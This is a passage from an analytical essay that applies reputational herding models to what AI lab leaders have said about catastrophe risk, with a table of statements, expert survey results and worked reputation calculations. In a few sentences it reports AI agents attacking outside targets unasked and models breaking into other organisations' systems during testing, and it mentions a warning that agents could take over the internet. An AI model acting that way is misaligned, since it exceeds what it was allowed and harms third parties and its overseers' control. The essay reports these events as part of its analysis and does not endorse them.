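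The contest theory predicts that outcomes will fall between the consensus and the forecast, as Zitzewitz found for company profits. Self-confident forecasters may overshoot in the same way, so it is useful to compare settings with different prizes. Overshooting should be greater where a single winner gets most of the attention, and smaller when forecasts are anonymous or the prize depends on accuracy rather than rank. Researchers need an outcome to measure overshooting, but not to compare named forecasts with anonymous ones or early statements with later ones.

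## What AI leaders have said about catastrophe and how far they agree

The models predict how a forecaster's statement depends on what peers have already said. To apply them to AI companies, we need to know each leader's exact words and the order in which they spoke. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all described AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival, but very few lab leaders have given a numerical estimate of the risk.

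### The main statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the short statement was meant to help. Reputation may be part of that difficulty, since a person who signs alongside many others is less likely to look eccentric. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed.

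In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column put Elon Musk's estimate of the risk of catastrophe at up to 20% and Amodei's at 10% to 25%. Amodei gave the 25% figure on stage that September. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay warning that superhuman AI could do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

In June 2026, several leaders signed a second joint document, *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), which two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised. According to Quartz (2026), the signers asked Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, to guard against biological weapons. They included Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Rivals may have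 been able to agree on the rule because it would apply to DNA suppliers, some of whose executives also signed, and would not slow down any AI company. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that its writers ask almost every AI leader in private which risk worries them most, and that nearly all name a pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly to stop. The column mentioned that some of these leaders had just signed the letter.

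In August, a reporter asked Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. She replied "It's not zero" and said that anything more precise would be a guess. Ibrahim had signed the 2023 statement too (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*).

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had started to speed up AI research, which could outrun people's ability to control the results, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then try to reach agreement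 with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

Altman and Musk backed Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development that day (Murphy, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, 2026). ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) quotes Altman. Hassabis also backed the call (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Within days, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined to back it (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026).

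The table lists these statements in order. None of the speakers runs a Chinese company.

| Date | Speaker and occasion | Statement | Outcome and time span | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, joint statement | Reducing the risk should be a global priority | Extinction; no number or date | Center for AI Safety |
| By June 2025 | Musk, occasion not given | Up to 20% | AI destroys the world; no date | Axios |
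| By June 2025 | Amodei, occasion not given | 10% to 25% | Described variously; no date | Axios |
| By June 2025 | Pichai, Lex Fridman's podcast | Optimistic, but the underlying risk is "pretty high" | "p(doom) scenarios"; no number or date | Axios |
| July 2025 | Musk, after the release of his company's Grok 4 model | "Most likely it'll be good" | Undefined; no number or date | Axios |
| 17 September 2025 | Amodei, Axios AI+ DC Summit | 25% | Things go "really, really badly"; no date | Axios |
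| 26 January 2026 | Amodei, 38-page essay | A "real danger" without quick intervention | Civilisation-level damage; no number | Axios |
| June 2026 | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman, letter to Congress | DNA suppliers should have to screen orders | Biological weapons; no number or date | Quartz |
| August 2026 | Ibrahim (not a company head), interview with Fortune | "It's not zero" | Extinction; no date | Royle |
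| 12 September 2026 | Amodei, essay | Companies must slow down | Agents could take over the internet; 6 to 12 months, no probability | Amodei |
| 12 September 2026 | Musk, in response | Backs Amodei's call | None given | Murphy |
| 12–13 September 2026 | Altman, post on X | Progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" | None given | ABC7 |
| 12–13 September 2026 | Hassabis, post on X | The "direction is correct", but details need refining | None given | Hindustan Times |
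| By 16 September 2026 | Zuckerberg, post on X | Each lab should set its own safe pace | None given | ABC News |

### Why the numbers cannot be compared

Only Musk and Amodei have percentages in the table, and they may not be estimating the same thing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The same article describes Amodei's 10% to 25% as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, but in June 2025 Axios had treated the figure as the chance that AI wipes out humanity.

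Amodei's answer in September 2025 was looser still. Asked about AI destroying humanity, he said he hated the term "p(doom)", then gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of them going "really, really well". These add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mediocre outcome. He was probably conveying that the stakes are high in both directions rather than estimating the probability of a defined event.

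Because the estimates may cover different outcomes, the lower one can imply a higher chance of extinction. If Amodei thought one in five of the very bad outcomes would be extinction, his 25% would imply a 5% chance of extinction. If Musk's 20% refers entirely to extinction, he would then consider it four times as likely as Amodei does.

Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, put the odds of extinction at 10% to 20% within three decades, according to Royle. If the risk were the same every year, a 20% chance over thirty years would be about 7% over ten. Musk and Amodei gave no time span, so their figures can't be converted this way.

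A probability may also describe the danger before or after people respond to it. Pichai called the risk high but was still optimistic because, he argued, humanity becomes more likely to unite to prevent a catastrophe as the risk rises. Axios reported that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts about both cases. The experts gave a 12% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if people took steps to reduce the risk, and more than 20% if they did not.

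That survey counted more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in damage, as a catastrophe. The takeover of the internet that Amodei described would qualify even if nobody died, since he thought it might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He gave a date for the takeover but no probability, and he gave no date for his 25% estimate.

### Where they agree

Every leader in the table takes the risk at least seriously enough to ask for precautions. That includes Zuckerberg, who wrote that AI companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, and that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe.

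They also agree that development should continue. Altman said that pacing does not mean stopping, and Amodei said that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. Amodei thinks that not building the technology would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. None of the statements in the table commits the speaker's company to stop, although many people outside the companies want them to.

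The private agreement about pathogens is useful evidence because concern for reputation is less likely to distort it than a public statement. A leader who tells a reporter about a fear in private, and is then counted in a total, is in a similar position to an economist answering an anonymous survey, though the leader may still want to impress the reporter. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported a claim by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, that executives moderate their wording in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, public statements understate what the speakers believe, as the models predict for warnings about events that the audience thinks unlikely.

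*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called the September endorsements a rare moment of agreement between competing labs. But the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement together three years earlier and the DNA letter in June. In September they agreed for the first time on a remedy that would affect their own companies.

### Where they differ

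Estimates of the risk range from Ibrahim's "not zero" to Amodei's 25%. The table has no number for Altman, Hassabis, Suleyman or Zuckerberg. Altman told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", which is a reason not to give an estimate.

They also differ on timing. In June 2025, Pichai expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to take a bit longer than five years. Amodei's 2026 warning was about the next 6 to 12 months. Both could be right, since a swarm of agents could take over computers without being generally intelligent, but they suggest very different degrees of urgency. Ibrahim doubts that anyone can predict the future, and is as sceptical of Musk's claim that money won't matter by 2036 as of precise odds of disaster.

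The leaders disagree most sharply about remedies. Amodei wants companies to coordinate but thinks some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Altman said companies should start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation. Zuckerberg rejected coordination, arguing that every lab already has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to move at a safe pace. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote of the Muse delay. He also wanted companies to devote most of their computing power to serving people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself.

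According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, Zuckerberg's argument relies on market forces and competition. This places him closer to Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can." Ten days later, Zuckerberg was still arguing that firms could pause on their own (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026).

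### Lab heads and the heads of large technology companies

Heads of specialised AI labs have usually sounded more worried than heads of large technology companies. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the 2023 statement. In June of that year Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast." In a magazine profile that November, Huang said he had never worried about the technology. In 2018 Jeff Bezos, then running Amazon, had called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped.

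Leaders within the same company also disagree. Microsoft's Suleyman signed the June 2026 letter and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement, although Nadella is not worried. Wang signed the letter for Meta three months before Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. Hassabis, who works for the same parent company as Pichai, endorsed the pacing plan. People who manage AI research thus tend to join collective warnings even when their chief executive is more relaxed. They may know more about the systems or care more about what other researchers think.

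Pichai and Musk are exceptions. Pichai runs one of the world's largest companies and called the risk high. Musk has warned about AI for over a decade while running several large companies, and now has his own AI lab.

If the models apply, there may therefore be two peer groups, each with its own standard statement. A lab head who said AI was nothing to worry about would stand out among other lab heads, but the same remark would be ordinary from the head of a chip company. In Zwiebel's model, managers keep to the standard of the industry their employers compare them with, and Zuckerberg could plausibly choose either group as his comparison.

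### How each leader's position has changed

Altman's statements have changed the most. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, six months after signing the extinction statement, he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. In a September 2024 blog post about the future of AI, he did not mention extinction, and the only downside he named was disruption to jobs. Two years later he endorsed a slowdown.

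Amodei's estimate of the risk has barely changed, since the 25% he gave in September 2025 was the top of his earlier range, but his proposed response has changed a great deal. He wrote in the pacing essay that slowing AI in 2023 would have "made little sense", because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he wanted every leading company to slow down, and he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.

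Amodei says he changed his mind because AI models are becoming more powerful. This explanation avoids implying that his earlier decision was wrong, which is the inference managers fear in Prendergast and Stole's model. The explanation may well be correct, but a leader who cared only about reputation would want to give the same one.

In 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. By July 2025 he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly, and said he would at least like to be alive to see it. In September 2026 he again favoured slowing down.

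Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. His 2026 warning against a race towards self-improving AI brings him considerably closer to the lab heads, though he rejects their plan. Pichai's view has changed less. In April 2023 he told CBS that the downside of AI was that humanity might at some point lose control of it, and he said something similar two years later. Judging by his joint statements, Hassabis has also been consistent. The June letter is only one statement, so it can't show whether Suleyman's view has changed.

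Altman and Amodei both sounded more optimistic in the autumn of 2024, when Amodei published a long essay on AI's benefits, and more alarmed in September 2026. Their tone could have changed together because they copied each other or because they reacted to the same events. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, and Meta disclosed a similar case in early August.

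### Is there a first speaker?

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, manager A always chooses first and manager B then responds. The statements of September 2026 seem to fit this order well. Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, and by 12:47 p.m. that day, California time, Murphy had reported that Altman and Musk supported it. Hindustan Times reported Hassabis's endorsement while it was still Saturday evening in California. All three rivals agreed with Amodei within a day, too quickly for any of them to have gathered new evidence.

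The phrase "pace the frontier" had already appeared in July in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Another signer, Stephanie Chan, commented that many prominent leaders, including Hassabis, had already publicly supported the ability to slow down. Musk had wanted a pause since 2023. Amodei was the first chief executive to present this plan, but at least two of the three who backed him had taken a similar position earlier.

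Who takes a position first also depends on the subject. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence in 2015, before Anthropic was founded. Musk supported a pause when Amodei thought it pointless. In the model, B has not yet taken a position and follows A, who has. These AI leaders had all taken positions before, so Amodei might equally be joining the others in his essay.

Zuckerberg had seen all three endorsements before he dissented. Under the strong form of herding that Scharfstein and Stein defended, he would have endorsed the plan anyway. His dissent would be enough to show that not everyone gave in to the pressure to agree, and Huang dissented too.

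### Do leaders hear one another first?

AI leaders clearly respond to one another in public. Altman, Musk and Hassabis were responding to Amodei's essay, and Zuckerberg's post made sense only as a reply to it, although he named no company. They also see more than manager B does in the herding model, because Amodei published nearly 4,000 words of reasons. A leader who found those reasons persuasive would endorse the plan even with no concern for reputation.

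In the earlier example with correlated signals, A and B herd only when one of them hears the other first. Suppose they had to speak at the same moment. If B had a bad signal and honestly reported it, B's expected reputation would be 0.50. If B claimed a good signal instead, B would often contradict an honest A, and B's expected reputation would be only 0.36. Both managers would therefore be honest, even though they still want to look able.

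A joint letter publishes all the names at once, but it provides this protection only if nobody knows who else will sign. If the organisers of the June letter approached the executives in turn and mentioned the names they already had, each later signer knew about earlier choices, like Banerjee's diners. Outsiders would see only the final list, so they could not tell who had signed first or discount the later signatures. They might then count five famous names as five separate judgements when there were only one or two.

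### Are the choices coarse enough to copy?

In the herding model, manager B can copy manager A exactly because there are only two options. An executive asked to sign a letter also has only two options. Two leaders who privately put the chance of extinction at 2% and 40% could both honestly sign the 2023 statement. Almost anyone could also agree with Ibrahim that the odds are not zero. Hassabis endorsed a direction but left the details open, so people who disagree about the details could endorse it too.

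Most of the agreement among lab leaders is at this coarse level. That fits Ottaviani and Sørensen's result that an expert who wants to look well informed can convey which way the evidence points but not how strongly. The same pattern could also appear if the leaders were speaking honestly and shared a general worry but had not settled on a number.

AI leaders' statements mostly differ once they get more specific. Musk and Amodei have put percentages on the risk, but the other lab heads have not, although they have had more than a year to do so and percentages would be easy to copy. On remedies, Amodei and Altman disagreed about the role of government on the same weekend that they agreed about slowing down, and Zuckerberg had his own plan. A leader who only wanted protection from blame could have repeated Amodei's three steps word for word.

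## Whether a lab leader's judgement of danger can be known

In the reputational models, people copy their peers, or move away from them, to look able. The models can explain what lab leaders say about catastrophe only if somebody is assessing how well those leaders judge danger. Most of what the public knows about these leaders concerns a different ability, building a successful AI company.

### Two abilities

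Commercial skill shows quickly in products, customers and revenue. In Holmström's formula, if luck varies as much as ability, an employer's starting belief about ability has only one eleventh of the weight after ten years of results. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no such results to test them, so the starting belief about a leader's judgement of danger keeps all its weight.

Investors treat analysts roughly in line with the formula. Chen, Francis and Jiang, in *Investor learning about analyst predictive ability*, found that investors react more strongly to an analyst's forecast when the product of the accuracy and length of the analyst's record is larger. For an analyst with no record, that product is zero, and investors have only their prior beliefs to go on.

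The ability to predict what AI systems will be able to do falls somewhere between these two. Such predictions can be checked within a few years, and they help in judging danger. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* survey asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity over a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. A lab leader who knows how fast AI is improving therefore has an advantage in estimating the danger. The rest of the estimate depends on how people respond, which the forecasters disagreed about. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one that large could happen.

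A forecaster's short-run record does not help much in choosing between estimates of long-run danger. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate prediction records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 questions that have since been settled. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was by 2100. The accurate forecasters may still be better judges of catastrophe, but they were about as divided as the rest, so a listener who trusts them still has to choose among their estimates.

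### Does success carry over?

Audiences might nevertheless treat a successful founder as a good judge of danger. Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, tested how far prestige in one subject affects whom people copy in another. They put 397 people into online groups to answer 100 quiz questions on geography, art, languages and the weights of objects. On each question a player could answer alone or copy another player. In the first round, players who wanted to copy saw the others' scores on the topic. In the second, they saw only how often others had copied each player, the experiment's measure of prestige.

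Players overwhelmingly preferred prestige earned on the same topic. When the only alternative was a random ID number, they chose prestige from a different topic about nine times in ten, but they copied on only 7% of questions, compared with 14% to 20% in the other groups.

That was sensible, because scores on different topics had correlations of 0.29 to 0.55. Nobody knows how strongly skill at building companies correlates with skill at judging danger. Suppose a founder is better at building companies than 999 people in 1,000. If the correlation is 0.4, which is typical of the quiz, we should expect the founder to judge danger better than about 89% of people. If it is 0.1, the figure falls to about 62%.

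Listeners may also fail to notice that the abilities differ. Brand and colleagues labelled the topics clearly and let everyone try them, but they suggest that a person unfamiliar with science might see a physicist and a biologist as the same kind of expert. The public could easily do the same with a person who sells AI and a person who studies its dangers. Holding a formal position may add to the effect. Brand and colleagues describe research among the Tsimane of Bolivia in which the men villagers listed as important did not know more about medicinal plants, but were more likely to hold such a position.

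People rely less on prestige when they can see who is good at the task. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task* (2020), an earlier experiment by the same group, included a pilot study in Finland in which players copied prestigious people least when information about success was freely available. Nobody can supply that information for forecasts of catastrophe, so audiences have little to go on except prestige gained elsewhere. The models' assumption that evaluators form an opinion of the relevant ability therefore holds in part, since audiences probably do form one, but mostly from evidence about other things.

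### What outsiders believe at the start

Scharfstein and Stein assume that the market starts with the same estimate of both managers' ability. This assumption has some support for lab leaders, because all of them have succeeded commercially. That success may set them apart from the public, but it does little to show which of Altman, Amodei and Hassabis is the better judge of danger.

Audiences can also draw on the public statements that leaders have been making about AI for years, though. A listener who is already worried will probably think better of a leader who gives warnings, while an unworried listener will probably think worse of the same person. Listeners' existing views differ widely. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on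 AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event began. The paper attributes the gap partly to differences in wording and answer format, partly to AI's progress between the two surveys, and partly to who was surveyed, since the Harvard audience had chosen to attend.

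Graham's model fits better because it allows reputations to be strong and unequal, but a lab leader's reputation may also differ from one listener to another. Suppose Amodei has spoken first, and a second leader, whom everyone thinks 50% likely to be a good judge, has evidence that contradicts him. Among listeners who think Amodei 90% likely to be a good judge, honestly contradicting him lowers the second leader's expected reputation by 41 points, by the formula used earlier for newsletters. Among listeners who think Amodei only 20% likely to be one, the loss is 6 points. If the audience is split evenly between these two groups, the average loss is about 23 points.

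We also cannot assume that a reputation is accurate. *Pundits and Quacks* (Rudiger and Vigier, 2014) models traders who learn about a financial expert by deciding whether to follow the expert's advice. This learning can stop for a time, so that an expert of low ability keeps a good reputation and continues to move prices, although traders almost always learn the expert's true ability in the long run. Scharfstein and Stein's assumption of equal starting beliefs fails for lab leaders, and Graham's looser assumption holds only within a single audience.

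### Do leaders know their own ability?

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, managers know no more about their own ability than the market does. Forecasters who are confident enough in their own ability, however, will dissent. Ottaviani and Sørensen calculated that, when half of all forecasters are able, a forecaster needs to be 67% confident of being able to dissent if able people always see the same evidence, and 55% confident if their evidence is independent.

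Lab leaders know things that outsiders don't. They can use unreleased models and read the results of internal safety tests, and the companies themselves disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. But leaders can have better evidence without knowing how well they interpret it. A leader could learn something about how well they do so by privately predicting the results of each new safety test and keeping score. That would mostly measure skill at predicting what models do, and the forecasting tournament gives little reason to think that the leader could use the score to judge whether to trust their own view of catastrophe.

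Ibrahim, an executive with this kind of access, made the clearest admission of uncertainty, calling any precise figure a guess. Ibrahim also told Royle that the pandemic had been a reminder that people don't always see catastrophic risks coming. Altman's remark about unknown waters also suggests uncertainty. Amodei's 25% may not reflect greater confidence, since a person can name a number without much faith in it, and he disliked the question.

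The assumption that leaders don't know their own ability therefore probably holds for judging danger. But a leader who merely believes their judgement is good would still dissent, because the thresholds depend on what forecasters believe about their own ability. Founders of successful companies have often been right when others doubted them, and they may infer, as their audiences do, that being right about business makes them good judges of danger. In that case they would speak more independently than the herding models predict, even though they were no better informed.

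Lab leaders' access to inside knowledge also affects how well the public thinks they can judge danger. If the public thinks this knowledge makes 90% of lab leaders good judges, a leader must be 93% to 99% sure of their own ability before they benefit from contradicting a peer. If the public thinks hardly anyone can judge such a question, and puts the share at 10%, being 11% sure is enough. A reputation for inside knowledge therefore discourages leaders from disagreeing with each other.

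Scharfstein and Stein's related assumption, that people learn nothing about their own ability from their signal alone, clearly fails. Suppose everyone shares the median researcher's 5% estimate, half of leaders are good judges who read the evidence correctly 80% of the time, and the rest are right half the time. Good judges would see signs of catastrophe 23% of the time and poor judges 50%. A leader who sees such signs should therefore lower the probability they assign to being a good judge from 50% to 32%. Someone alarmed about an event that most people think unlikely has a reason to doubt their own judgement and keep quiet.

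### What 272 independent experts said

Even if lab leaders cannot measure their own judgement, we can compare it with that of other informed people. The largest recent study of such people's views, which Axios reported, is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Jess Graham and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Most worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine said that they worked for a frontier AI company, so few would have had a lab leader's access to unreleased models.

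The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated the severity of only those in which they claimed expertise. For each of these risks, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

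Experts estimated the risks under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. On average, the 120 experts on dangerous capabilities put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 21.5% in the first scenario and 12% in the second.

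The 12% is for catastrophic harm from "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems that become able to deceive people, design weapons, attack computers or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from criminals, the system's own aims or a malfunction. As Axios reported, "catastrophic" covers a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. It also covers civilisation-scale harm to something like privacy or democracy, but it does not mean extinction. We can't add the 12% that experts gave separately to weapons and cyberattacks, because the categories overlap. An AI that helped somebody make a biological weapon could belong in either.

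The figure is also a mean, which a minority of very worried people can raise considerably. In Grace's survey the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%. If the lower half of those researchers averaged 2%, the upper half must have averaged about 30%.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may be more worried than other experts, since its members volunteered for a survey about AI risk and rated the subjects they had chosen to study. Of the 826 people the researchers invited through trackable channels, 163 took part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection bias, framing effects and anchoring as general weaknesses of expert surveys. Saeri and colleagues also deliberately kept their description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

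The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel was less alarmed. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together these imply about a 15% chance by 2031. Saeri's experts gave a single category of risk almost as high a chance with safeguards in place, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Their broader list of harms accounts for some of the difference. The institute's median expert gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030, even if AI advances rapidly.

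### Would able judges agree?

Scharfstein and Stein's strongest form of herding requires able people to see the same evidence and make the same mistakes. Lab leaders share much of their evidence. Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI, Amodei worked there before starting Anthropic, and Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Their companies build similar systems, and nearly all the leaders Axios questioned privately named the same fear, an engineered pathogen.

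In the 2022 tournament, good forecasters were wrong together. They estimated the chances that AI would reach the scores it later achieved on three language-model benchmarks, and that it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. A superforecaster who underestimated the speed of AI progress did so alongside many other good forecasters, so a sensible evaluator would not have thought much less of that person for it.

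Estimates of catastrophe show much less agreement. Saeri's experts had read one another's reasons, and because they were anonymous, no particular answer would have done much for their reputations, yet they still differed sharply over the probability of the worst outcomes. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes an earlier project in which small groups of experts with opposing views spent months in structured discussion and barely converged. The paper concludes that the two sides differ mainly over causes and predictions, and less over moral values. If informed people can share their evidence for months and still disagree, two excellent judges of danger could easily give different answers. Estimates of 5% and 25% are both well within the experts' range, so neither shows that the person giving it is a poor judge.

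In the earlier two-manager example, contradicting a peer lowered a manager's expected reputation from 0.50 to 0.33 if able people always see the same evidence, and to 0.45 if their evidence is independent. A lab leader's loss would be somewhere between these two, and the disagreement among experts suggests that it would be nearer the smaller one.

The correlation must also be what Ottaviani and Sørensen call "differential", meaning that able people's signals coincide more than other people's do. Disagreement is damaging in the model because two able managers would have agreed, while two unable ones might not. But poor judges might also share their errors, if they read the same papers and trust the same misleading tests. If two unable managers in the two-manager example always get the same signal as each other, just as two able ones do, then exactly one of A and B must be able when they disagree,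 and it is equally likely to be either. B can then expect a reputation of 0.50 after honestly contradicting A, the same as B started with, but only 0.45 after copying A, so B tells the truth.

Lab leaders may well be closer to this case. Everybody in the industry sees much the same research and builds systems in much the same way, so a poor judge at the head of one company would probably absorb the same mistaken assumptions as a good judge at another. The assumption of correlated signals thus holds in part, because the leaders' evidence overlaps heavily. But nothing shows that it overlaps more among the better judges, as it would have to for agreement to be a sign of skill.

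## What happens when a forecast may never be scored

In the models of Scharfstein and Stein, Zwiebel, and Graham, evaluators can check a result, whether an investment's payoff, a manager's performance or a share price. Evaluators may never be able to check a forecast of AI catastrophe this way. If everyone dies, nobody is left to credit the people who warned. If nothing happens, a person who said 25% can point out that they gave that outcome a 75% chance.

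None of the three models covers a forecast that may never be scored. The calculations below extend the earlier two-manager example and are not Scharfstein and Stein's. As before, half of all managers are able, able ones read the evidence correctly 80% of the time, and the rest are right half the time. The high state is now a catastrophe and the low state a safe outcome, each equally likely at the start. A has warned of catastrophe. B speaks next and has a private signal that points to safety.

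### No verdict at all

Suppose first that able people always see the same evidence and that nobody learns the outcome. Of the 1,600 pairs counted earlier, both managers saw alarming signals in 500, and B was able in 300 of those. In another 300 pairs, A's signal was alarming and B's was reassuring, and B was able in 100 of those. An audience that believes both managers report their signals truthfully will therefore put the probability that B is able at 0.60 if B agrees with A and 0.33 if B disagrees.

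When the audience could see the outcome, B could expect 0.56 for agreeing and 0.33 for disagreeing. Hiding the outcome raises the gain from agreeing from 22 points to 27. It also removes any reward for being right, because B now gets 0.33 for standing alone in either case, instead of 0.53 when right and 0.13 when wrong. An audience that understands B's position will ignore what B says, as it did in the original equilibrium, and the penalty for dissent will still lead B to agree.

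When the audience knew the outcome and the evidence was independent, B was indifferent between honesty and copying, at 0.45 either way, because the audience could ignore A's opinion when it judged B. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) proved more generally, in *Reputational cheap talk*, that if experts' signals are independent and the audience sees the outcome, each expert in a group faces the same incentives as an expert alone.

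Without an outcome, the tie between copying and dissenting breaks in favour of copying. A's warning is now the audience's best clue to the truth, since A is right 65% of the time. An able B would agree with A in 59% of cases and an unable B in 50%, so agreement raises B's rating to 0.54 and disagreement lowers it to 0.45. B therefore now gains from copying even if able people don't make the same mistakes. B loses nothing by dissenting only when poor judges share their errors as fully as good judges share their evidence, because B is then rated 0.50 either way. That case may be the closest to the AI industry.

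The first speaker, A, has no peer to match, but without a verdict the audience can compare A's words only with its own expectations. If listeners think catastrophe is 10% likely, they expect able people to see alarming evidence 26% of the time and unable people to see it 50% of the time. They will rate a lone A at 0.34 for warning and 0.60 for reassuring, whatever happens later. Listeners who think catastrophe is 70% likely will rate A at 0.55 for warning and 0.43 for reassuring. When the outcome was visible, a lone forecaster had no incentive to misreport as long as the audience's starting probability was between 35% and 65%. With no outcome, that is true only at 50%.

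### When only the safe outcome counts

Many forecasts could still be scored. If the dangerous period passes and people are still alive, they can look back and judge those who warned. Nobody can look back on an extinction, so survival is the only outcome an audience could ever see.

In the earlier table, if the outcome is safe, B is rated 0.46 for having joined A's warning and 0.53 for having contradicted it. Contradicting A therefore raises B's final rating by 7 points, but agreeing raises the audience's interim rating of B by 27. Agreeing is better for B unless B gives the final rating more than about 79% of the weight, because 0.79 × 7 is about equal to 0.21 × 27. If B expects to work for another twenty years and cares equally about each of them, the final rating would have to arrive within about four years to have that much weight, which is far too soon for a forecast that runs to 2100.

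B's statement reveals nothing about B's signal. When both outcomes counted, B's evidence mattered because it changed how likely B thought each verdict was. Now only one verdict is possible, and its value to B doesn't depend on B's evidence. B therefore warns below 79% even with reassuring evidence, and reassures above 79% even with alarming evidence.

There is a narrow exception if B also allows for the chance that no verdict will ever come. B puts the chance of a safe outcome at 50% after a reassuring signal and at 26% after an alarming one. B would therefore reassure after a reassuring signal only if the verdict carried at least 88% of the weight, and after an alarming signal only if it carried at least 93%. Between those two figures, B would report either signal honestly. A real executive would probably fall in that range only by chance.

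The table gives B's rating for repeating A's warning and then for contradicting it. The top row shows the ratings B expects with a reassuring signal. The other two rows are the same for any signal.

| What the audience eventually sees | Able people share evidence | All evidence is independent | Poor judges share errors too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either outcome | 0.56 or 0.33 | 0.45 or 0.45 | 0.45 or 0.50 |
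| No outcome | 0.60 or 0.33 | 0.54 or 0.45 | 0.50 or 0.50 |
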